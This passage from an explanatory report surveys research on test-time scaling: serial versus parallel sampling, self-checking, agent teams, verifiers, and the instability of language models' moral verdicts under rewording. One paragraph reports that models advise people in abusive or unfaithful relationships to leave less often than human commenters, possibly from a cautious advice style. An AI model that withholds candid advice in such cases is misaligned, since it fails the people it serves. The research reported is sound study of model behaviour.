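At DeepSeek's peak prices, a single answer from Opus, the stronger model, was cheaper and more accurate than choosing among three from DeepSeek. Off-peak prices are half as high, which would make the three DeepSeek answers slightly cheaper than the one from Opus. The differences between the DeepSeek rows are uncertain because each problem was run only once and 80.0% is only two more correct answers than 76.7%.

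### Attempts that copy earlier attempts

Serial attempts did worse than parallel ones, although they should do at least as well, because a model that can see its earlier work has more information than one that starts from nothing. Gu and colleagues tested three explanations for this gap.

The vote at the end of parallel sampling does not seem to explain its advantage over serial attempts. When the researchers took a vote over the serial attempts as well, accuracy on the AIME did not improve, and even with a perfect selector for both methods the gap remained or grew. Confusion from long inputs does not seem to explain the advantage either. When they placed up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant program code before each programming question, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy stayed between 61% and 63%.

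That left reduced exploration, meaning that the model tries fewer approaches. On one AIME problem whose answer is 735, Qwen3-14B's seventh and eighth solutions both gave 147, with the same false shortcut and nearly the same wording. Gu and colleagues represented each solution's meaning as a vector and measured how similar the vectors were, with 1 meaning that two vectors point in the same direction. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs, similarity averaged 0.88 between parallel solutions and 0.96 between serial ones. In Qwen3-14B, they also found attention patterns that researchers associate with copying earlier text, whether the earlier solutions were right or wrong.

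*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls these repeated answers attractors and argues that they are a common failure across serial methods. It also argues that existing evidence favors parallel sampling for models without special training, which Sharma and Chopra's results appear to contradict. Their side experiment with jokes, however, is consistent with the paper's account. Successive attempts by GPT-OSS-120B used a richer vocabulary than independent ones but covered a narrower range of topics.

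Sampling chains independently thus keeps a mistake in one from affecting the others, but mistakes the model tends to make in every chain still limit the accuracy of voting.

### Whether the model can check its own work

Serial revision needs a model that can recognize an error. In Reflexion, the model judges its answer and tries again if it finds a fault. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model Mirzaei tested, judged its answer correct on every question, so it never tried again, and the method amounted to a single chain of thought. When Mirzaei forced the retries, accuracy fell below that of a majority vote using the same compute.

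In a second test, Mirzaei separated judging from generating by drawing eight samples per question, then either asking the model to pick the best one or taking the most common answer. On MATH-500, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 52.0% when it picked and 69.3% with the vote. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.3% and 72.7%, too close to tell apart with 150 questions. Rewriting did not catch up with voting in the same way. With self-criticism, the larger model still scored 6.3 points lower on MATH-500 than with a vote that used the same amount of compute.

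In Yang and colleagues' tests, one round of criticism and revision hardly changed the results of two reasoning models, although they might be expected to revise better than the small models above, which predate the spread of reasoning models. Revision gained two correct answers and lost one over 120 attempts at mathematics problems, and gained none and lost one over 200 programming attempts. The two models already check their work within each chain, which may leave little for a separate round to find. On 160 tasks that involved operating apps, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 78 without reviewing its progress and 55 when it did so every two steps.

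Zhang, Guo and colleagues directly trained a ByteDance model in the missing skill, judging whether a program is correct. The model assessed about 160,000 candidate programs and was rewarded when its prediction matched the result of running the program. The share of approved programs that were correct rose from about 78% to 89%. They then trained the model on whole sequences of writing, checking and rewriting. Serial revision beat parallel sampling at every token budget only after this training.

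Better feedback from outside has a similar effect. Gu and colleagues gave the model the error messages from all the tests its program had failed, including hidden tests that it would not see in ordinary use. Serial attempts then caught up with parallel ones for Gemini 2.5 Flash and for a distilled model with 14 billion parameters, but not for one with 7 billion. Together, these studies suggest that another round of revision helps more than another sample when the model gets accurate information about what is wrong with its answer, and that another sample usually helps more when it doesn't.

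### Several chains, checked and revised

Many systems combine parallel sampling with serial revision, so that they can explore different approaches and also correct mistakes. Deep Think, a mode of Google's Gemini models, for example, works on several lines of reasoning at once, and compares and revises them before answering. Gu and colleagues describe such "parallel thinking" as parallel sampling that takes place while the system produces a single solution, because the user receives one answer instead of several candidates.

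Zhang, Guo and colleagues describe a comparable system in enough detail to follow each step:

1. Sixteen separate threads each write a program for the problem.
2. In each thread, the model checks the program eight times independently. Each check ends in a verdict of correct or incorrect, with reasons.
3. If all eight verdicts are positive, the thread stops. Otherwise the software picks one negative verdict at random, and the model rewrites the program with that criticism in view.
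4. Checking and rewriting continue for up to 16 rounds.
5. The system ranks all programs from all threads and rounds by their number of positive verdicts and submits the top one. If there is a tie, it prefers programs from earlier rounds, because a mistaken criticism can spoil a correct program.

A majority vote would not work here, since two correct programs rarely have the same text. The verdicts provide feedback for revision and the basis for the final choice.

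A single attempt used about 60,000 tokens and was correct on 34% of problems. One thread with repeated revision reached about 55% at 500,000 tokens and then stopped improving. Running 16 such threads raised accuracy to about 61% but used 7.6 million tokens per problem, about 15 times as many as one thread. Further revision in a single thread could not have produced this gain, since different threads follow different strategies and one may succeed where another is stuck.

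The design also avoids very long single chains, which need compute that grows with the square of their length. When attempts averaged 100,000 tokens, one step of reinforcement learning took about four hours on 256 GPUs. Dividing the work into rounds keeps each chain shorter, and later rounds can still build on earlier ones.

A much simpler combination keeps the ordinary vote but uses the length of each chain as evidence. When a model answers the same question several times, its shorter solutions are more often correct, as the DeepSeek-R1 comparison showed. Zeng and colleagues therefore give each answer the score

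c / log l,

where c is its number of votes and l the average length of the chains behind it. Suppose seven chains averaging 5,000 tokens give one answer and eight chains averaging 20,000 give another. The scores are 0.82 and 0.81, so the shorter chains narrowly win. With 16 samples on the AIME, this raised R1-Distill-32B from 72.9% to 73.8% and lowered QwQ from 51.3% to 50.9%.

Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning*, adjust the strength of this preference for shorter chains after each question. At the start, a chain one standard deviation shorter than average counts for 0.73 of a vote, and a chain one standard deviation longer counts for 0.27. The method then treats each majority answer as correct and updates the weights to fit. They report consistent gains over plain voting across 11 models and eight sets of questions,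 with almost no extra computation. But if a model's chains often agree on wrong answers, the method would learn the wrong weights.

### Agents that share findings

AI agents can run programs and use other tools for hours. They produce partial results and failed experiments that could help other agents before any of them has a final answer. Park and colleagues tested the effect of letting identical agents share these while they work.

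The agents have no assigned roles and no leader. Each claims a numbered slot and declares an approach that differs from those already taken. The agents write their findings and failures to a common log, with enough evidence for others to reproduce them, and record measured results on a shared board. An agent may adopt another's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and should then keep at least one variation of its own, so that the group doesn't converge too early.

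The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 grid games whose rules and goal the player must work out by playing. Each game has six to ten levels. Park and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely finishes a game alone, to compare teams of agents with independent agents. They counted a game as solved if any one agent finished it.

| Agents | Games solved by a team | Solved by the same number of independent agents | Independent agents needed to match the team | Tokens those agents used, relative to the team |
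|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 13 | 3.8 times |
| 5 | 8.0% | 2.2% | 33 | 4.9 times |

A team thus performed as well as at least four times as many independent agents. The advantage is smaller when measured in tokens, because each team used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of agents working alone. The gains also came from only a few games, since teams of five solved just four of the 25 even once. On one of these, LP85, teams of five succeeded in 65% of their attempts, while all 64 single agents failed. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now do well on the benchmark without help, so the effect may be this large only for a model near the edge of its ability.

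On LP85 and another game where teams did well, Park and colleagues also gave a single agent five times the usual number of actions, the same total as a team of five. That agent did far worse than the teams on LP85 and never finished the other game, which teams solved in 15% of attempts, so running longer did not make up for the lack of sharing. But a team of five that split one agent's budget did worse than the single agent on both games. Across the whole benchmark, independent agents were ahead until each had written about 400,000 tokens, because teams first spend effort on coordination.

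Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. Suppose a task requires m discoveries in order, and agent i needs time Xᵢⱼ to make discovery j. The fastest of several independent agents finishes at

minᵢ Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ,

while a team that passes on each discovery at once finishes at

Σⱼ minᵢ Xᵢⱼ.

If one agent needs one hour for the first discovery and nine for the second, and another needs eight and two, each takes ten hours alone. Together they take three, because each makes the discovery it is quicker at. If agents search independently, and each has the same chance of making the next discovery however long it has already searched, a team of k needs on average 1/k of the time a single agent does. If the agents imitate each other so closely that only g distinct searches remain, the team needs on average 1/g of that time.

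In one of their runs, three agents built on each other's work in this way while writing a program to pack irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. The first proposed placing each piece where it touched the most others, but its version was slow and barely improved the score. The second read the description in the log, rebuilt the idea without looking at the code and made it fast enough to use. The third extended the rule to count contact with the walls of the rectangle. The team scored 0.945, beating both the best of 60 single agents (0.883) and the previous record (0.894).

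All of this depends on the agents knowing whether they have made progress. If only one stage of a task can be checked, then m equals 1, the two formulas give the same time, and sharing brings no advantage. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is close to this case, with 89 command-line tasks where the official test runs only at the end. Teams of two completed 60.7% of the tasks, while at least one of two independent agents succeeded on 62.4%. These results show no advantage from communication, though the difference is only one or two tasks and the independent agents had a grader to pick the better result.

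Agents that debate without a measure of progress may talk each other into mistakes. In Mirzaei's tests, three copies of a model debated for two rounds and then voted. They scored 2.3 to 5.6 points below a vote without debate that used the same amount of compute in all four comparisons, although none of these differences was reliable by itself. Park and colleagues suggest that agents in such debates sometimes give up a better solution for a worse one because they can't tell which is better.

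### What a verifier changes

A verifier turns coverage into accuracy, and this can reverse the choice between many chains and one long one. Suppose a budget of 160,000 tokens buys either 20 chains of 8,000 tokens or a single chain that uses it all. Each short chain is correct 5% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. The long chain is correct 50% of the time. By the bound from Li and Long, a vote over the short chains is correct at most 11% of the time, so the long chain is much better. But the chance that at least one short chain is correct is

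1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%,

so with a perfect verifier the 20 short chains are the better choice. This reversal requires that short chains succeed at least occasionally. On a large enough bridge graph, where they almost never do, a long chain wins even with a verifier.

The selection step often loses correct answers. Yang and colleagues had five models write three programs for each of 100 problems, and at least one program was correct in 457 of the 500 resulting sets. When the models chose among their own three programs, they submitted a correct one for only 376 sets, mainly because they often failed to return a choice. Submitting the first completed program in those cases raised the number to 437. Choosing the program that passed the most of the few example tests supplied with each problem raised it to 453, and reduced the cost by 12–49% because no model had to act as a judge.

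The mathematics answers came with no such tests. Given 292 sets of three answers, a model picked a correct answer in 186 cases and a plain vote did so in 182, a difference that could easily be chance. Qwen3-Next produced at least one correct answer to 38 of the 60 mathematics problems but submitted a correct one for only 30.

An imperfect verifier limits what further sampling can achieve. Suppose it accepts every correct answer, but also accepts a wrong one with probability f. If each sample is correct with probability s, and the system returns the first answer that the verifier accepts, that answer is correct with probability

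s / (s + (1 − s)f).

With s = 5% and f = 1%, 84% of accepted answers are correct. On a harder problem with s = 0.1% and the same f, only 9% are, because the verifier accepts about ten wrong answers for every correct one. Drawing more samples makes the verifier more likely to accept something, but it doesn't change either percentage. A system can make use of very rare correct answers only if its verifier accepts almost no wrong ones.

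In formal mathematics, mathematicians or AI systems write every step of a proof in a language such as Lean, so that a program can check it against fixed logical rules. A single correct proof is then enough, even if only one attempt in ten thousand produces it. The checker can also confirm intermediate results, so agents can safely build on each other's work.

Park and colleagues mention that roughly 10,000 agents working in parallel produced OpenAI's computer-checked solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Because a computer checked the proof, nobody has to count how many agents agreed with it. In each hour that all the agents ran, they did as much work as a single agent at the same speed would do in more than a year. The result shows how much parallel work people can use when a program can check the answer, but it doesn't show how the same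 effort would have fared if the agents hadn't communicated.

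## What repeated sampling shows about moral verdicts

Without an answer key, nobody can check directly whether voting improves a model's moral verdicts. The value of voting depends on how much the verdicts vary between samples and what the most common verdict is evidence of.

### Variation between samples

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measured the variation using 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models judged each post: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Each model had to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or reply that it needed more information. The temperature was 0.4, which makes sampling fairly predictable.

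Three runs with the same prompt gave identical verdicts on 96.1% of posts for GPT-4.1, the most consistent model, and on 86.6% for DeepSeek V3, the least consistent. For a random 200 posts, the researchers also drew 15 samples each and measured their spread with normalized entropy,

NE = −(1/ln 5) Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of samples that give verdict k. NE is 0 if all the samples agree and 1 if they are spread evenly over the five verdicts. A split of 14 to 1 gives 0.15. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043, so it must have given the same verdict all 15 times on at least 70% of the posts. DeepSeek V3 averaged 0.157.

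Majority votes over samples like these stabilize after a few samples. If a model gives one verdict 90% of the time and a single rival the other 10%, a majority vote returns the leading verdict 97% of the time with three samples and 99% with five. On most posts, a vote would return the same verdict as the first sample. Where two verdicts are nearly tied, the split matters more than which one wins.

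Answers on a graded scale vary more. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked 19 model configurations about responsibility in healthcare cases, ten times per condition, on scales of five or seven points. The median share for the most common answer was between 63% and 84%, depending on the question. Even at 63%, with a single rival answer taking all the rest, about 55 samples would reliably identify the most common answer.

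Psychologists have studied a human parallel called the "crowd within". When a person estimates the same quantity twice, the average tends to be more accurate than a single guess. Averaging with a second person's guess usually helps more, because one person's guesses share many of the same errors.

### Rewording the same dilemma

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrite the posts without changing the underlying conflict. They compared each new verdict with the tested model's most common verdict over three runs on the original post. Separately, they kept the text the same and changed how they asked for a verdict.

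| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A trivial detail added or altered, or a minor sentence removed | 7.5% |
| A sentence added that favors or blames the narrator | 10.8% |
| The whole post retold in the first or third person, without the forum's language | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions at all, only the dilemma | 55.0% |

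Some of these changes happened by chance. The study's baseline for chance is the share of posts on which three identical runs disagreed, which averaged 8.3%. That is too high for comparing one new verdict with an old one, because three runs have more opportunities to disagree. If the runs split between two verdicts, the chance that a single new verdict differs from the majority of three is between a third and two-thirds of 8.3%, or about 3% to 6%. So even the trivial edits probably changed a few verdicts, and the retellings changed several times as many as chance would.

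The researchers describe the retellings as shifts in point of view. Third-person versions changed 27.3% of verdicts and first-person versions 21.3%. The original posts were already in the first person, so the change of narrator can explain only a small part of the effect. Both versions also dropped the forum's slang, and the models judged them with differently worded instructions and labels. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that changing only the labels, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", shifted models' moral answers.

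Changing one sentence can reverse a verdict. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea, because caffeine tends to make her severely anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the post was rewritten to end with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of his question, those three blamed him. The new sentence reveals something about his attitude, so the change need not be a mistake, but what he did is the same in both versions.

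Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that how a model is asked affects its verdicts more than anything else they varied. Only the last row of the table supports this. The other two changes to the instructions altered no more verdicts than the retellings did. Those tests also used 100 posts selected to represent four verdicts equally, which gave extra weight to posts on which a model blamed everyone or no one. Verdicts on such posts are the least stable.

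The 55% is also uncertain. Without instructions, the models wrote free-form advice, and another model inferred a verdict from it. When choosing among five categories, that model agreed with one human reader only 48% of the time and with another only 56%. Still, the share of responses that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% with the usual instructions to 9.2% without them, which is too large a drop for misclassification alone to explain. The models may have given many of the verdicts in the main study only because the prompt required one.

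Repeated sampling helped identify unstable verdicts. For posts with an entropy of 0.4, the study's fitted curves gave a 35–55% chance, depending on the model, that a rewrite would change the verdict. At an entropy of 0.05, which is close to unanimity, the chance was still 15–25%.

### How a near-unanimous vote can reverse

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports 1.35 million trials in which ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google responded to 20 established dilemmas, each worded in many logically equivalent ways. A model that approves of an action should answer "yes" to "Do you approve?" and "no" to "Do you oppose?" With extended reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly answered "no" to both, but the size of this effect is uncertain because the data are incomplete.

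Huang describes such answers with three quantities. The model's stance θ runs from −1, firmly against an action, to +1, firmly for it. The pull of the wording is m, and s measures how gradually the answers change as the stance changes. The probability that a verdict favors the action is

p = σ((θ ± m)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ),

with a plus sign if the wording pulls towards the action and a minus sign if it pulls away.

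Suppose a model slightly favours allowing embryo selection in the question about selecting for intelligence (θ = 0.1), but is biased towards the word "no" (m = 0.3), with s = 0.1. Huang measured values of m and s in this range. A thousand samples would give roughly the following results.

| Question | What "no" means | (θ ± m)/s | Verdicts for allowing it | Verdicts against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
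| Do you oppose letting parents do this? | Allow it | 4 | 982 | 18 |
| Do you approve of letting parents do this? | Forbid it | −2 | 119 | 881 |

Either vote by itself would look decisive. More samples make both results, and therefore the contradiction between them, more certain. The verdict reverses because the stance has a weaker effect than the wording. With θ = 0.8, more than 99% of the verdicts would favor allowing embryo selection under either wording.

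Asking both ways can recover the model's leaning. In this formula, the two probabilities add up to more than 1 exactly when θ is positive, and here they add up to 1.10. Huang found that numerical ratings, balanced pairs of questions, and free-text answers classified by another model gave largely the same measure of a model's stance. The models therefore had fairly stable leanings on these dilemmas, which a single yes-or-no question could measure incorrectly. Every configuration showed at least one bias from the form of the answer, and the newest models were not consistently better.

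*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) reports a case in which changing the wording of a statement reversed the models' verdict. A repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. Each model was sampled 30 times on a statement about what he should do. Eight commercial models from US companies agreed with "He should rob the store" 40% of the time, but disagreed with "He should not rob the store" 98% of the time. A majority vote over the pooled samples would therefore reject the robbery under the first wording and the prohibition under the second.

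These answers could be consistent if the models considered the robbery permissible but not required, but human coders found that view in only one of 198 responses sampled across the study. The coders also found that 38% of the responses counted as endorsing an action did not endorse it, often because the reasoning after the verdict argued against the action. Some of the reversal may therefore come from models mishandling the word "not". Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the swings between wordings, so random sampling does not explain them.

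A short calculation shows why resampling one prompt doesn't help with this. Suppose a model's share of "allow" verdicts averages 60% over all fair wordings of a question, with a standard deviation of τ = 0.2 from one wording to another. Someone estimates that average from W random wordings with n samples each. The variance of the estimate is

τ²/W + v/(Wn),

where v is the average variance of a single verdict under a fixed wording, here 0.2. A thousand samples of one wording leave a standard error of 20 percentage points, nearly all of it from the choice of wording. Ten samples with ten different wordings give a standard error of 15.5 points.

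### Where people disagree

A model's samples might still be informative if their spread matched the spread of human opinion. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, tested this with 1,618 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum and 51,776 human judgments, each of which called the behavior acceptable or unacceptable. For each dilemma, they sampled as many verdicts from a model as there were human judgments, then compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts in each set.

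OpenAI's models were the closest to people, differing by about 25 percentage points on average. The models matched people well on dilemmas where nearly everyone agreed. Where people were split about evenly, the gap grew to 34 points, as it would if a model gave one of the two verdicts 84% of the time. The models usually favored "acceptable" on these dilemmas.

The samples already understate how much people disagree on disputed moral questions, and a majority vote would make this mismatch worse. A vote produces a single verdict, equivalent to a 100 to 0 split, which is 50 points off when opinion is evenly divided. Discarding wrong answers in mathematics loses nothing of value, but on a disputed moral question the minority verdicts may be the only sign in the output that people disagree.

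The size of the gap is uncertain because people and models read different texts. The human commenters responded to the original posts, while the models judged retellings that GPT-4o-mini wrote to disguise their source. Retellings changed roughly a quarter of verdicts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests, so some of the gap may come from the rewriting.

Other studies also find models too one-sided. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Kazuhiro Takemoto based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. Larger models shared people's average preferences but expressed them almost deterministically, while people's answers were more graded. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) reports that directly prompted models put too much weight on one answer to survey questions without a clear majority. Such questions are common.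 In 56.8% of the question-country pairs in one of the paper's two datasets, no answer had more than 60% support.

Models do not always match people, even when people agree with one another. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared models' replies with the top human comment on posts asking for relationship advice. Models were less inclined to advise leaving, and the gap widened from 0.17 on posts where at least half of the commenters favored leaving to 0.34 where at least 80% did. These posts included cases of abuse and infidelity. The difference could reflect a cautious style of advice, in which models recognize the problem but don't tell the person to leave.

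Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons behind the verdicts. The ten values that models mentioned most, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. The researchers then told the model to judge the dilemma in each sample by a few values drawn at random from those people cite on that topic. This reduced the average gap to 8 points, compared with 22 for a panel of different models. But the values came from the same human comments that supplied the target verdicts, so the method might do less well on new dilemmas. It also widened the range of verdicts by changing the prompt for each sample, which ordinary self-consistency does not do.

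### Moral truth or a record of training

By Condorcet's reasoning, a model's most frequent verdict is evidence of what is morally right only if the question has a correct answer and the model gives that answer more often than any other. The most promising argument that models can do this relies on the people whose writing they learned from. If most people are somewhat better than chance at moral questions, the majority view of a very large crowd is probably correct, and a model that has learned that view will usually be correct too. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) cites work on whether AI trained on many people's moral judgments could acquire moral expertise in this way. But if it can, the expertise comes from combining those people's judgments. One sample from the model already reflects most of the result, so a thousand more add little.

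The crowd's members also influence each other. Karge studies a standard model of such dependence, in which each voter follows a shared "opinion leader" with probability π and otherwise judges alone. Suppose people who judge alone are right 60% of the time, and the shared influence is a tradition that happens to be wrong. The share of people who reach the correct verdict is then

0.6 × (1 − π),

which falls below one half once π exceeds 1/6. Past that point, even an unlimited crowd is right only when the tradition is. When the leader is as accurate as the voters, the correlation between two people's votes is π², so a correlation of under 3% is enough to remove the theorem's guarantee. Majorities in many past societies accepted slavery, and a model trained only on their writing would probably have accepted it nearly every time.

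Defenders of the argument can cite models' success on the moral questions where people are most confident of the answer, but this is weak evidence of competence on disputed questions. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon (2026) found that on 500 items from an established ethics benchmark, models often chose the same label as most human annotators but gave different reasons, placing more or less weight on considerations such as harm, promises and desert. Models and people who reason differently can agree on every easy case and still disagree on a hard one.

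If a model's majority vote reverses from favoring an action to condemning it under an equivalent wording, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, so the model is not competent under both wordings. The size of the majority doesn't show which verdict is wrong because, as Sasahara and colleagues note, unanimous advisers look the same whether they are all right or all wrong.

The other reading is that the leading verdict mostly reflects how developers trained the model. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results fit this well. Any two of their four models agreed on between 63% and 77% of posts, although each model rarely changed its own verdict when asked again. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 would therefore often reach different majority verdicts, even with equally large majorities.

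*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) shows that training can narrow the range of a model's sampled answers, though it tested simulated survey answers rather than verdicts on dilemmas. Models answered the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, as respondents from twelve countries. The standard deviation of Llama 3.1 70B's answers was 1.22 times that of the human answers before any training as an assistant, and 0.59 times after the first stage of that training. Accuracy in predicting individual answers rose by only 0.9 percentage points over the same stage. In two models that Ziaei trained further on the survey, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 barely widened the spread.

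The tendency to answer "no" may have a similar origin. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans. 404 Media reports that the human participants did not show this tendency, and that the study links it to the fine-tuning that companies use to make chatbots behave well.

The best reply to this reading is that a verdict can come from training and still be correct. Models also learn mathematics through training, and people's moral convictions aren't false just because they come from upbringing. But developers can train a model on mathematics problems with known solutions, as DeepSeek-AI did, and moral training has no comparable check. It depends on human writing and on what developers and raters consider good behavior, which may or may not reflect the reasons that make a verdict correct. The imagined 640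 votes against embryo selection would show how the model leans under one wording. More samples would only repeat that result, so deciding whether to trust it would require examining the model's training and the arguments for its verdict.

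## What longer reasoning does to moral verdicts

Sampling a model again mostly confirms the verdict it already tends to give. Longer reasoning could change that verdict, because the model can raise an objection in one step and answer it in the next. Researchers have no answer key to show whether such changes are improvements, so they have tested this indirectly, by checking whether reasoning makes models agree with one another, give the same verdict under different wordings, resist bad advice, or act in line with their own verdicts. The results are mixed, and most of the tests used short chains.

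### Switching reasoning on and off

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 scenarios to five models with reasoning turned on and off. The weights stayed the same, so the setting was the only deliberate difference. The scenarios ranged from trolley problems, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save five, to current disputes such as editing embryos' genes. Each model answered each scenario three times per setting. Each time, it chose one of two verdicts and then one of six labels for the ethical theory it had relied on, such as utilitarian (judging by consequences) or deontological (judging by duties and rights). Madur compared the majority answers under the two settings.

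| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdicts changed | Stated theory changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

These chains are too short to test deep reflection. Claude's 33 tokens amount to a sentence or two, and Qwen's 2,639 to about four pages. The million-token deliberation on embryo selection imagined earlier would be almost 400 times as long as Qwen's average. Google's lowest setting doesn't turn Gemini's reasoning off completely, so the comparison for Gemini is between a little reasoning and slightly more. The two models that reasoned longest also changed the most verdicts, but Gemini reasoned more than GPT-5.5 and changed fewer, so five models can't establish a trend.

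Chance explains some of the changes. Under a single setting, a model's three verdicts differed on up to seven of the 100 scenarios. For a model with seven such scenarios, another three verdicts under that setting might reverse the majority on three or four of them. Reasoning therefore probably had a real effect on DeepSeek and Qwen, but the one changed verdict each for Claude and Gemini could easily be due to chance.

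Madur concludes that reasoning changes the moral theory a model states more often than it changes the verdict. But the theory labels were also much noisier than the verdicts. They differed across three identical runs on 4 to 22 scenarios, about as many as changed when reasoning was switched on. A choice among six labels can vary more than a choice between two verdicts, so these figures do not show that reasoning leads models to justify the same verdicts differently.

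### Agreement on disputed cases

Agreement among the five models hardly changed overall. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.78 without reasoning and 0.79 with it. Madur looked separately at the 21 scenarios on which the models had disagreed without reasoning. The average number of model pairs that agreed on these scenarios, out of ten possible pairs, rose from 5.4 to 6.7 with reasoning. Agreement increased on ten scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven.

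The statistical evidence for this increase is weak. One test gave p = 0.026, but Madur made about 20 comparisons, and the result is not significant after correcting for that many. Alpha on the disputed scenarios rose by about 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.36, which includes zero.

How Madur selected the scenarios would also produce some increase by itself. Some of the original disagreements arose by chance, and these would tend to disappear in any second measurement, even one without reasoning. Some unanimous verdicts would also become split by chance, and four of the 79 unanimous scenarios did become split. The disputed scenarios gained about 26 agreeing pairs and those four lost 16, so agreement across all 100 scenarios rose only from about 90% of pairs to 91%. A second run without reasoning would show how much of the gain on disputed scenarios is due to selection.

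Madur also tested ten cases in three versions each, which differed in details such as a person's race, religion or age. Without reasoning, DeepSeek's verdict depended on the version in three cases, and GPT-5.5's and Qwen's in two each. With reasoning, each of the five models was inconsistent in just one case. But the improvement comes from only four cases, and some of the details, such as a criminal record, might be morally relevant.

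Reasoning can bring models' ratings of responsibility closer to people's while their decisions remain far from the ones people make. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* compared seven models with reasoning on and off, using cases in which two patients need the same kidney and one has harmed their own health. In five of the seven, reasoning raised the ratings of that patient's responsibility, which generally brought them closer to human ratings. But with or without reasoning, the models overwhelmingly chose to allocate the kidney at random, while 67.6% of human participants gave it to the other patient. The models' reasoning typically mentioned the patient's responsibility but gave priority to equal treatment as the fairer approach. Many ethicists would defend that position, so the difference from human opinion doesn't show that the models reasoned badly.

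### Re-checking and unstable verdicts

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested whether reasoning makes a model's moral verdicts depend less on how a dilemma is presented. They gave 1,200 original and edited Reddit posts to four reasoning models (o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B). Overall, 19.4% of verdicts still changed when the posts were edited.

They conclude that explicit deliberation does not make verdicts more stable. In their main study, ordinary models changed 12.4% of verdicts when the text of a post changed, and 22–28% when only the format of the instructions changed. However, the 12.4% comes from the full set of posts, while the 1,200 posts used to test the reasoning models included a larger share of unstable cases. The result therefore shows only that plenty of instability remained with reasoning, and the reasoning models might have been somewhat more stable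 than ordinary models on the same posts.

Three of the four models exposed their reasoning, which provided 9,831 chains. Another model labeled 45.8% of these chains as containing re-checking, such as testing a conclusion against the facts or considering another interpretation. When models re-checked a post under all three formats of the instructions, the verdicts agreed across formats only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when there was no re-checking. Different models also disagreed more about the posts that prompted the most re-checking.

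Re-checking might cause this instability. In one of the mathematics studies described earlier, models often abandoned a correct answer after explicitly reconsidering it, and they could abandon a reasonable moral verdict in the same way. QwQ-32B re-checked the most and was the least stable, with 22.9% of its verdicts flipping, compared with 17–19% for the other models. Its chains often moved from one alternative to another with the words "but wait", without settling on a consistent conclusion. But QwQ differs from the other models in many other ways, which could also explain its instability.

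The other possibility is that ambiguous posts cause both the re-checking and the instability. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva favor this explanation because when one model re-checked a post, other models did so 85.2% of the time. That is weaker evidence if it means that at least one of the other two models re-checked, since this would happen by chance about 71% of the time at the overall rate of 45.8%. Still, ordinary models, which don't write long chains of reasoning, also changed their verdicts most on the posts where repeated samples disagreed. Some posts are therefore unstable without any visible re-checking, so ambiguity probably explains much of the pattern.

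Researchers could separate the two explanations with the method that Zhou, Rong and Lin used on mathematics problems. They copied a chain of reasoning just before a re-check and made the model answer immediately from the copy. With moral cases, this could at least show whether re-checking makes verdicts more or less consistent across wordings of the same dilemma.

### Reasons given before and after a decision

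Whether a model reasons before or after choosing affects the kind of justification it gives. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025) used 640 scenarios in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. Models either reasoned step by step and then chose, or chose and then explained. A second model sorted the reasons into 16 types, such as maximizing the number of lives saved, which is consequentialist, or protecting the vulnerable, which is deontological.

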